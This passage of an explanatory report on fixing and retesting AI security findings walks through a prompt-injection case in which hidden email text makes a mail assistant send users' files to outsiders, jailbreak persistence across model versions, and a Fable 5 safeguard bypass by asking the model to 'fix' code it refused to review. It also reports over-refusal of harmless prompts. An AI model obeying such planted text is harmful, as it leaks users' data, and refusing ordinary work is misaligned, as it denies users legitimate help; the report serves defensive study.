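Confirmation burdens users much less than the classifier does, but its value depends on how carefully they read the prompts. Only about one confirmation in 670 would be an attack, so people could easily get used to clicking "yes". If the assistant asked about all 2,000 files, the share would fall to about one in 6,700. The confirmation screen should show the full address and the name of the file, and ordinary software should fill these in, because the hidden text could influence a description written by the model.

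Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, examine user confirmation in an email and calendar assistant much like this one. They warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that emails are harder to review through a voice interface than on a desktop screen. Even a vigilant user could miss private data hidden in the text of a reply. They also advise against treating messages to colleagues as safe. Exempting these messages from confirmation would not let a file leave the organisation, but an attacker could still use the assistant to ask a coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

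Confirmation is still the better first choice for MA-014. It covers every route the hidden instruction can take, and the deployer can build it without waiting for the model's developer. The company could add the classifier later if it can reduce false alarms.

### Retraining the model

Only the developer, or someone else with access to the model's weights, can retrain it. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft retrained its small Phi-3 models, now of historical interest, in a "break-fix" cycle. A red team attacked a candidate model, its findings guided the next set of training examples, and the retrained model went back to the red team. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to prompts the red team had used. The reduction may have been smaller on new prompts, because the same team's findings had shaped the training. Microsoft also trained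 the later Phi-3.5-MoE for safety, but role-playing over several messages still overcame that training.

The Phi-3 models also show that retraining can make a model refuse harmless prompts. On a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful prompts and 26.4% of harmless ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%. Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium, 81.5%, but only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones.

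Microsoft used the same approach for the next generation, Phi-4. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's red team spent two weeks attacking the model, and developers addressed several risky behaviours with further rounds of safety training. OpenAI now automates much of the cycle with GPT-Red.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, review Microsoft's wider experience up to October 2024. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair because a mitigation can introduce new risks. The purpose is to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, and they do not expect the process to end in a secure model.

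Their review also includes a finding that was fixed without changing any model. A video-processing product used an outdated software component, which let an attacker upload a malicious file and reach the company's internal systems. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. An owner should therefore check whether a finding is an ordinary software fault, which may have a complete fix, before choosing among the slower options.

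### Redesigning the system

A redesign starts from the assumption that hidden instructions will sometimes fool the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that work towards this, and two suit an email assistant particularly well.

In a plan-then-execute design, the assistant decides what to do before it reads any outside text. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can't add a step, though it can change what the email says. If the user asks only for a summary of new mail, the plan has no step for sending files, so the MA-014 attack fails.

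In a dual-model design, one model plans the task and uses the tools but never sees outside text. A second model reads the text but has no tools. It stores its answer under a label, such as "reply draft", and ordinary software inserts the answer when the planning model uses that label. The planning model never reads the answer, so instructions hidden in the text can't reach it. However, those instructions can still cause the reading model to write something false or include private information it has access to.

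Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect neither design to make an email assistant much less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger writes. Some useful requests, such as "do whatever this client asks", require the assistant to act on a stranger's instructions. Under either design, the assistant would have to refuse such a request or ask the user for approval.

A more recent design builds the limits into how the agent generates its actions. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks where some of the material the agent reads contains a prompt injection. The agent had an ideal policy for each task, stating exactly what it was allowed to do, and no attack succeeded, even when the attacker could keep adapting. This is strong evidence that a system can enforce a good policy, but someone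 still has to write one for real users, whose requests are often vague. A policy for answering email also has to allow the assistant to send a reply.

The mail assistant's company is unlikely to finish a redesign by 6 December. It could add confirmation by then to address MA-014, and record the redesign as a longer project under the general problem of prompt injection.

### Repairs made with the US and UK institutes

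OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they fixed findings from CAISI and UK AISI. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws that let testers take over another user's agent in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for carrying out tasks on a computer. By OpenAI's account, CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, perhaps so quickly because the attack depended partly on conventional software faults.

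UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining classifiers. Several product changes closed gaps that let harmful material through unmoderated. OpenAI doesn't say how long each fix took, but putting a classifier through several rounds of attack and training clearly takes longer than patching software.

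Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how the right repair can differ between findings. Anthropic patched some weaknesses that let prompt injections past its classifiers. But when the government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers, Anthropic restructured the safeguards, because a patch would have left similar attacks open.

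Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of one such restructuring. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers, so neither processed the whole exchange. Its replacement evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, which is about half the rate, though two is too few for a precise comparison. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find. Testers spent an average of 27 hours on each of the four they found in the old system, and 100 hours on the only one they found in the new system. The new system cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic then developed the cheaper two-stage arrangement.

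### Quick fixes or long research

Researchers disagree about whether developers can deal with jailbreaks by fixing them as they appear. Peng and colleagues present rapid repair as an alternative to searching for a model that resists every jailbreak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current types of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees, however much developers improve training and filters.

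Evidence for quick fixes includes Sangfor's closure of 14 threats and the sharp increase in the time UK AISI needed to break a model's biological safeguards. Davies attributes such gains to targeted work by developers, including separate classifiers and extra training. More capable models were not much harder to break in the Gray Swan competition, where differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. Waiting for models to become capable enough to resist jailbreaks on their own therefore looks like a poor strategy.

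UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, and Davies expects attackers to keep improving as defences do. Paid testers found no jailbreak that got full answers to all the target questions past an intermediate version of Anthropic's new classifiers. Experts outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version withstood 1,700 hours of testing, but the earlier episode is a reason for caution about that result too. Peng and colleagues point to computer vision, where a decade of research and thousands of papers on resisting manipulated images brought little progress.

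Fixing findings one at a time can reduce harm, though it will never make the model secure. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it, but that prompt may be hard to find. Although a jailbreak that takes an expert team 100 hours to find is still a vulnerability, most people who would misuse the model couldn't find it.

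Rapid repair is least suitable where one successful attack could be catastrophic, because the developer learns of the attack only after it has worked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their method also depends on someone noticing the attack. A developer worried about biological weapons needs safeguards that hold the first time. The mail assistant's company can tolerate slower improvement, provided it searches its logs for leaks.

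A company can also use its own records to judge when patching has stopped helping. If skilled testers take longer to find each new prompt injection, the patches are making the system harder to attack. If they keep finding new ones in an afternoon, the company should work on a redesign instead.

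## Testing the fix and keeping it working

A company should close a finding only after someone has tried hard to beat the fix. The tester replays the original attack, tries variants that the fix's developers have not seen, and then has an attacker who knows how the fix works look for a way around it. The tester also checks that harmless uses still work, and the company adds the attacks to the tests it runs on every later version.

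### Replaying the original attack

Suppose the mail assistant's company releases a quick fix for MA-014 while its engineers build the confirmation screen. The fix is a filter that removes text resembling the reported instruction from each email before the assistant reads it. A tester sends the original email 200 more times, and the assistant leaks nothing.

The filter clearly did something. If the leak rate were still 3%, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.97^200, or about 0.2%. But the true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest plausible rate, the tester asks at what rate p a clean run of n attempts would happen only 5% of the time:

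(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n attempts causes a leak, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on the leak rate. For 200 attempts without a leak, the bound is 1.5%. At that rate, someone who sends fifty emails has a 53% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.985^50). Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a leak, and fifty emails would then have at most a 5% chance of causing one.

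Even 0.1% may be too high for an attack as easy to repeat as email. Someone who sent 50 emails to each of 1,000 users could expect up to 50 leaks. The company should choose the bound it needs before the retest and use it to calculate the number of attempts. If it chooses afterwards, it will be tempted to accept whatever bound it reached.

A clean result is also meaningful only if the attack reached the assistant. With the test mailbox disconnected, the assistant would have leaked nothing in 200 attempts either. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, uses a positive control to catch this problem. The control is an authorised action that must succeed in the same run as the attack. If it fails, the verdict is "inconclusive". If it succeeds, the verdict is either "violation" or "no violation observed", and Garware stresses that "no violation observed" does not prove safety. For the mail assistant,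 the control could be a user's own request to send a test file to an outside address. The tester could also send the hostile email to the unfixed release 4.2, where about six attempts in 200 should still succeed.

The retest must judge success the same way as the original test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried attacks written in less widely used languages on three open-weight models. The average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% when another model judged the content. A company that changed its grader between the original test and the retest could record a fix that never happened. This problem doesn't arise with MA-014, because the tester checks the outgoing mail.

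### Variants that the fixers have not seen

The tester next sends a reworded email that the filter's builders have never seen. It works in 8 of 200 attempts, or 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. That is no better than the 3% measured before the fix, so the filter blocked the original wording but left the vulnerability open.

OpenAI may once have done something similar. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreaks from online communities on three versions of GPT-3.5. The last version refused many of the jailbreaks that had stopped working, even when the attached question was "what is the result of 1 + 1". This suggests a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak's text, regardless of the question.

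Whoever builds the fix should not see the variants, because a fix built from a set of examples will usually pass a test on the same examples. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a test can miss in ordinary software. One AI agent patched a known vulnerability, and another then attacked the patched program. Across 101 vulnerabilities, the attacker found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first one. The final patch had to block every new exploit found this way. The researchers then tested that patch on attacks that neither agent had seen, and it blocked 84.7% of those that the software's official fix also stopped, compared with 78.1% for a patch written in a single pass.

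People write incomplete patches too. In 2016, the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its intended folder. Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that the fix stopped the reported attack but still let an archive write to some neighbouring folders. The maintainers closed that gap more than nine years later.

Variants should use other routes into the system as well as other wordings. Garware's main example is PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents. It should load local code as a tool only if its operator has allowed this. The developers tried to fix a vulnerability by adding a check in two places, but they missed a third. Replaying the original attack on version 4.6.31 suggested that the problem was gone, but harmless test code still ran through the third route. That route received its own vulnerability identifier, and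 version 4.6.32 closed it. This is the only case in Garware's small sample where the replay and the variant test disagreed, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. For MA-014, the obvious second route is the calendar invitation already in the tracker.

The number of variants matters as well as the number of attempts. Even if a tester sends 20 different emails many times each and they all fail, about one in seven emails of that kind could still work. A variant also stops being a fair test once the builders have seen it, so after the reworded email goes into the tracker, the next retest needs new variants.

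### An attacker who knows the fix

Attackers can study a fix and design an attack around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, a model trained to resist prompt injections, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed public test set and 96% of the adapted ones.

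Nasr and colleagues used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time. Automated attacks may have since overtaken human ones, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than human red-teamers in its 2026 comparison. A company can still use both, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving the human attackers details of the defence.

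In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test showed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and later broke in again. The rounds were part of continuing contests, so they are not independent trials.

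For MA-014, the company could give a tester the filter's rules, a copy of the fixed assistant and at least as much time as the first attack took to find. The tester should record how many hours and attempts each success took. If no attack succeeds, the tester should record the total hours and attempts so that others can judge how much that result is worth.

Fixes that rely on ordinary code may do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and tried to extract secrets from nine protected set-ups. It eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. It did not beat ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02%, but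 only for attacks like those the attacker tried. Code can also look for a known secret more easily than it can recognise everything private in a mailbox.

The planned confirmation screen also runs on ordinary code, so testers can check it without the model. A test program can request the file transfer directly, thousands of times and by every route the assistant can use. This is much quicker than testing with the reworded email, which leads the model to attempt a leak only about eight times in 200. Even if the screen appeared all eight times, it could still be failing up to 31% of the time. Garware tested PraisonAI in a similar way, by calling the framework's own functions. Testers still need to run some complete attacks by email, because the direct test would miss a fault elsewhere in the product.

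### Fixes that failed in ChatGPT and Comet

In June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI about ShadowLeak, a vulnerability that let an outsider steal data through ChatGPT without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI notified Radware of a fix on 3 September. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a second set of attacks, which the company reported on 26 September. One closely resembles MA-014, because a hostile email makes ChatGPT leak private data when the user asks for help with the inbox. OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could open links, to stop data leaving that way, but the new attack got data out without breaking the restriction. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

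The restriction had blocked one technique for extracting data, but the user needed private data protected against all of them. Testers of the mail assistant can reduce this problem by checking whether any file reaches an outsider, including through features the fix did not change.

A second case involves Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported on 25 July 2025 that instructions hidden in a web page could take over the assistant. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. Another test on 13 August indicated that the vulnerability was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack.

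PPC Land reports that Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed, and that Brave found new prompt injections through screenshots two months after the August fix. Chaikin and Sahib give no success rates or numbers of attempts for any retest, so outsiders cannot tell how much each fix achieved. Their post does show the value of retesting within a day, and why testing should continue after a vulnerability "appears to be patched".

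### Checking that harmless use still works

A filter that removed every email would also pass all the attack tests, so the tester has to run ordinary tasks before and after the fix and compare the results. By the rule of three, a filter that damages none of 1,000 harmless test emails could still damage up to 0.3% of the harmless emails it handles in use, which is 3,000 a day for this assistant.

A random sample will also contain few of the emails that the fix is most likely to mishandle. The tester should add harmless messages that resemble the attack, such as a colleague's genuine request for a contract or a security newsletter that quotes a prompt injection. Researchers are starting to build tests like this for changes inside a model. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed jailbreak failures so that people who try to fix them by editing a model's internal activity can measure how much the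 edit harms its behaviour on similar prompts.

### Keeping the fix in later versions

Known jailbreaks tend to become less effective as models improve. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed 11 published methods on 12 models and found lower success rates on newer ones, particularly within the same model family. *SoK* (2026), a review that includes more than 48,000 attack attempts, reports the same trend.

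A jailbreak's success rate can take months to fall, and some jailbreaks keep working. In *Do Anything Now*, jailbreaks from the main online communities worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. By the November version, about 71% of them had success rates below 10%. Three jailbreaks from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more recent exception. The public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked every time, and DeepSeek could have caught this before release by replaying a single prompt. Struppek and colleagues developed two more attacks in about 45 and 150 minutes, and each worked 99.6% of the time. Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every area they tested, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry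 and coding.

A newer model can also be easier to attack overall. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 hostile prompts to four models and later to their successors. The prompts' success rates rose from about 4–7% for GPT-4o to 26–27% for GPT-5, and from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19–20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere the paper gives overall increases of 8% and 10%, which do not match these rates, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Both newer models refused outright less often.

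Replaying old attacks can miss such a decline. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to develop new attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed them on the other three:

| Model | Success of attacks developed for it | Success of attacks developed for the other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | within 1.4–7.9% |
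| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

Gemma 3 would have seemed fairly secure if tested only with replayed attacks from other generations, but it was the easiest to break with new ones. Mitra ran each search only three times per model, too few to establish statistical significance, but Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run.

Claude Fable 5.1 may be easier to jailbreak than the older Fable 5. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, with 15,652 attempts against each. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which could explain some of the increase. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request, succeeded at most 0.2%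 of the time against the two older models, so testing with only those would have made both models look almost unbreakable.

The mail assistant's company therefore needs a regression suite, a set of tests that it repeats whenever it changes the model, instructions, tools or filters, even if the product's version number stays the same. It also needs a new red-team search on each major release. For each past finding, the suite should contain the original attack and several variants. MA-014 has 12 emails, and about 100 attempts with each are enough to catch a return of the old 3% rate, so this finding needs about 1,200 attempts per run. People who train the model or write filters should not have access to all the tests, or the suite will gradually measure how well they have learned the tests.

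A deployer should also retest after installing a supplier's update, because public records of fixed versions can be wrong. Garware found that vulnerability databases implied a flaw in the agent framework CrewAI was gone from every release after 1.10.2rc1. The flaw was still present in version 1.11.0, and the test no longer detected it in 1.11.1.

### Whether a fix that can be beaten is worth having

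Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether each defence could be beaten. They did not study how much that would cost a real attacker. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Making a safeguard harder to break is useful because most attackers have limited time and skill. A safeguard will stop many of them if it takes UK AISI's experts hours to break instead of minutes, or if it costs a hundred times as much to beat as a rival's, a gap seen on the AI Security Leaderboard.

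That benefit can disappear quickly if somebody publishes a working attack, because everyone else can then copy it, as with the 15-minute attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benefit is also small when one discovery is enough to attack many people. An attacker who needs an afternoon to find a wording that beats the mail assistant's filter can send it to every user the same evening. The filter is still worth having for a few weeks, but it doesn't justify extending the deadline for the confirmation screen.

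### Closed, reduced or open

| Status | Evidence needed | Example for MA-014 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | No valid retest, or the attack or a close variant works about as often as before | The text filter: 0 leaks in 200 with the original email, 8 in 200 with a reworded one |
| Reduced | Attacks still work, but much less often or with much more effort, including variants the fixers had not seen | A confirmation screen that always appears but that some users approve |
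| Closed | The original attack, unseen variants and an informed search all fail, with enough attempts to meet the bound set beforehand; controls and harmless tasks succeed; the attacks are in the regression suite | The assistant can no longer send files by any route |

An inconclusive retest leaves a finding open. "Closed" applies to the version and settings that the tester used, and the record should name them.

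The confirmation screen would probably be rated "reduced". Suppose the reworded email still works on the model 4% of the time and users refuse 90% of the resulting requests. The leak rate per email would fall to 0.4%, but an attacker who sent it to fifty users would still have an 18% chance of getting at least one file.

Small retests make it easy to give a fix too favourable a status. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested patches for skills, which are packages of instructions that an AI agent loads for particular tasks. Hidden instructions succeeded in 13 of 30 runs before the patches and three of 30 afterwards, which is good evidence for "reduced". The paper also describes two of the five skills as fully closed, because the hidden instructions succeeded in none of the six runs on each after patching. Six clean runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%. In one of the three runs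 where the hidden instructions still succeeded, one model did not follow the patch's instruction to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement. A deployer using the same patch would need to retest it on its own model.

For now, the tracker should list MA-014 as open, show both results for the text filter beside that status, and keep 6 December as the due date for the fix.

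## Deciding what to do while a vulnerability stays open

The mail assistant's company reproduced MA-014 on 5 November and has until 6 December to fix it. By 6 November, the company must decide what the assistant may do in the meantime. The company can keep the assistant running and record the risk, watch the assistant more closely, limit its features or users, delay the next release, or withdraw the product.

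### What each choice costs

At 10 hostile emails a day and a 3% success rate, the assistant will leak about nine files in 30 days. The tester's confidence interval of 1.4% to 6.4% gives a range of four to 19 files. The text filter hardly changes this estimate, because reworded emails still get past it.

Switching off file sending to new outside addresses would stop these leaks. Users ask the system to send files to such addresses about 2,000 times a day, so over 30 days they would have to send 60,000 files themselves. At a minute each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about 110 hours for each leak prevented. If an hour of a user's time is worth $40, preventing one leak costs about $4,400. A hospital would probably pay that to protect a patient's records, while a business whose files are mostly brochures might not.

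A narrower limit costs much less, about $440 per leak prevented. The assistant would refuse only the 200 requests a day in which the user has not typed the address, so users would have to send 6,000 files themselves over 30 days. Engineers can also build this limit sooner than the confirmation screen, because it needs no new design.

| Choice for the 30 days | Expected leaks | Files users must send themselves |
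|---|---|---|
| Keep running and record the risk | 9 | 0 |
| Search the logs every day for files sent to new addresses | about 9, discovered sooner | 0 |
| Refuse to send files to addresses the user has not typed | close to 0 | 6,000 |
| Refuse to send any file to a new outside address | close to 0 | 60,000 |
| Withdraw the assistant | 0 | All of them, and users also lose summaries and drafts |

Closer monitoring works best when the company can stop or reverse the harm. The company can't recall a leaked file, but a daily search would still let it warn the victim and see whether attacks were increasing. Delaying a release helps only with features that users don't have yet. For example, if the next version of the assistant will also read chat messages, the company should hold that feature back, because it would give attackers another route and nobody depends on it yet. Withdrawal makes sense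 when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, or when no narrower limit works.

The narrow block is the best choice for MA-014. If the block takes three days to build, the company can expect about one leak in that time. It could prevent that leak by refusing to send any files to new outside addresses until the block is ready. Hospitals could keep the stricter limit until the fix arrives.

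### Who accepts the remaining risk

The finding's owner can propose how to handle the risk but shouldn't approve the proposal, because accepting the risk makes the owner's deadline less pressing. The person who approves it should have the authority to switch the feature off and be accountable for a leak. That could be the executive in charge of the product for a High finding and the chief executive for a Critical one. The head of security should be able to record an objection and take it one level higher. A developer cannot accept a risk on behalf of a hospital that deploys its product. The hospital has to decide for itself, and it needs the facts to do so.

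The acceptance should be in writing, so that someone who wasn't there can see what the signer knew. Once the narrow block is running, the one for MA-014 might read:

> Hidden text in an email or calendar invitation can make the assistant send a user's file to an outsider. The company expects about nine leaks in 30 days (range four to 19) if it places no limits on the assistant. Since 9 November the assistant has refused to send files to addresses its user has not typed. None of 3,000 test requests got past this block. An attacker may still be able to get private text into a draft reply, and nobody has measured how often this works. The company decided against refusing all files to new outside addresses because this would affect 2,000 files a day. The security team searches the logs daily. The head of product accepts the remaining risk until 6 December 2026, and the head of security agrees.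 This acceptance ends early if the team finds a leak or somebody publishes the attack. If nobody renews it, the assistant will stop sending files outside the organisation on 7 December.

An acceptance has an expiry date because the facts behind it change. An attack can become public, the product can gain users or permissions, and the person who signed can leave. A risk that seemed tolerable for a month may also be intolerable for longer. Without the block, nine leaks in 30 days would become about 110 in a year. Accepting a risk with no end date is much like closing the finding without fixing the vulnerability.

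The default on the expiry date matters as much as the date itself, because a busy team will let an acceptance run if it continues until somebody objects. In the example, file sending stops unless someone signs again, so the people who want the feature have a reason to finish the fix. Each renewal should need a more senior signature and state how many leaks the company has found so far.

Somebody should also review all the accepted risks together, because managers who each accept one may never notice the combined risk. If a company has accepted ten findings, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a given month, the chance of at least one serious incident that month is about 40%.

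### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic publicly accepted a risk of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government testers, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower ones. It relied on several layers of safeguards, monitoring, and a new policy of keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the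 government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable code that contained known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but repaired it when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

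*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he worried about every developer's most capable models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

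Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the product withdrawn. In its only public explanation, Amazon said that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable, but it remained unclear who had started the tests.

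On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the model could not remain available.

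Technical staff from both sides then met to review the evidence. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He cited "significant progress" but reserved the right to change the licence requirements, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

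Fable came back with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable itself can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

### Whether the order was justified

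The government's case rested partly on how Anthropic had responded. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks also argues that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says the first call contained no details, only the demand to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

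Journalists describe Lutnick's letter differently. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. A Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he named a danger without giving evidence for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

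In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said that several weaker models had matched what Fable did for Amazon's researchers in its own tests. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

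Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass. She wrote that programmers need a model that can fix a flaw, explain it and test the repair, so any attempt to block this would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has long experience of export controls on security tools. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. Their support is weaker evidence about the bypass because, according to Moussouris, they had not read Amazon's report.

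There were also reasonable arguments for the order. Kahn notes that a model has to find a vulnerability to fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in other people's code. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *American government takes down Claude Fable* argues that an attacker doesn't need a universal jailbreak and could switch to another narrow one whenever the first stopped working. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model without safeguards too dangerous for public release. If people could easily bypass those safeguards, the public version could be dangerous too, and governments intervene over risks of that size in other technologies.

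Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing unusual, but a safeguard that fails on an easy task might also fail on a hard one. Mowshowitz, who thinks the finding was trivial, describes a test that could settle whether this safeguard would. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find. They would try to exploit the software using Fable and the reported technique, and compare the results with those from the weaker models.

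A short pause would have been reasonable on 12 June, while that question was still open. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and disputed the reasons afterwards, partly because a future request might be better founded. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have avoided the order. But once Anthropic had shown what other models could do, the evidence for keeping the model offline for nearly three weeks was weak. The evidence for withdrawing Mythos 5 was even weaker, because it had fewer safeguards to bypass and its users were trusted organisations defending their own systems.

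The order also lacked much of what a good risk acceptance contains. It applied "until further notice", so nobody had to justify it again by a set date. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that such a decision needs a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest it and independent checks. A published threshold would also have helped the government respond to critics who accused it of acting out of hostility to Anthropic. A week after the order, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

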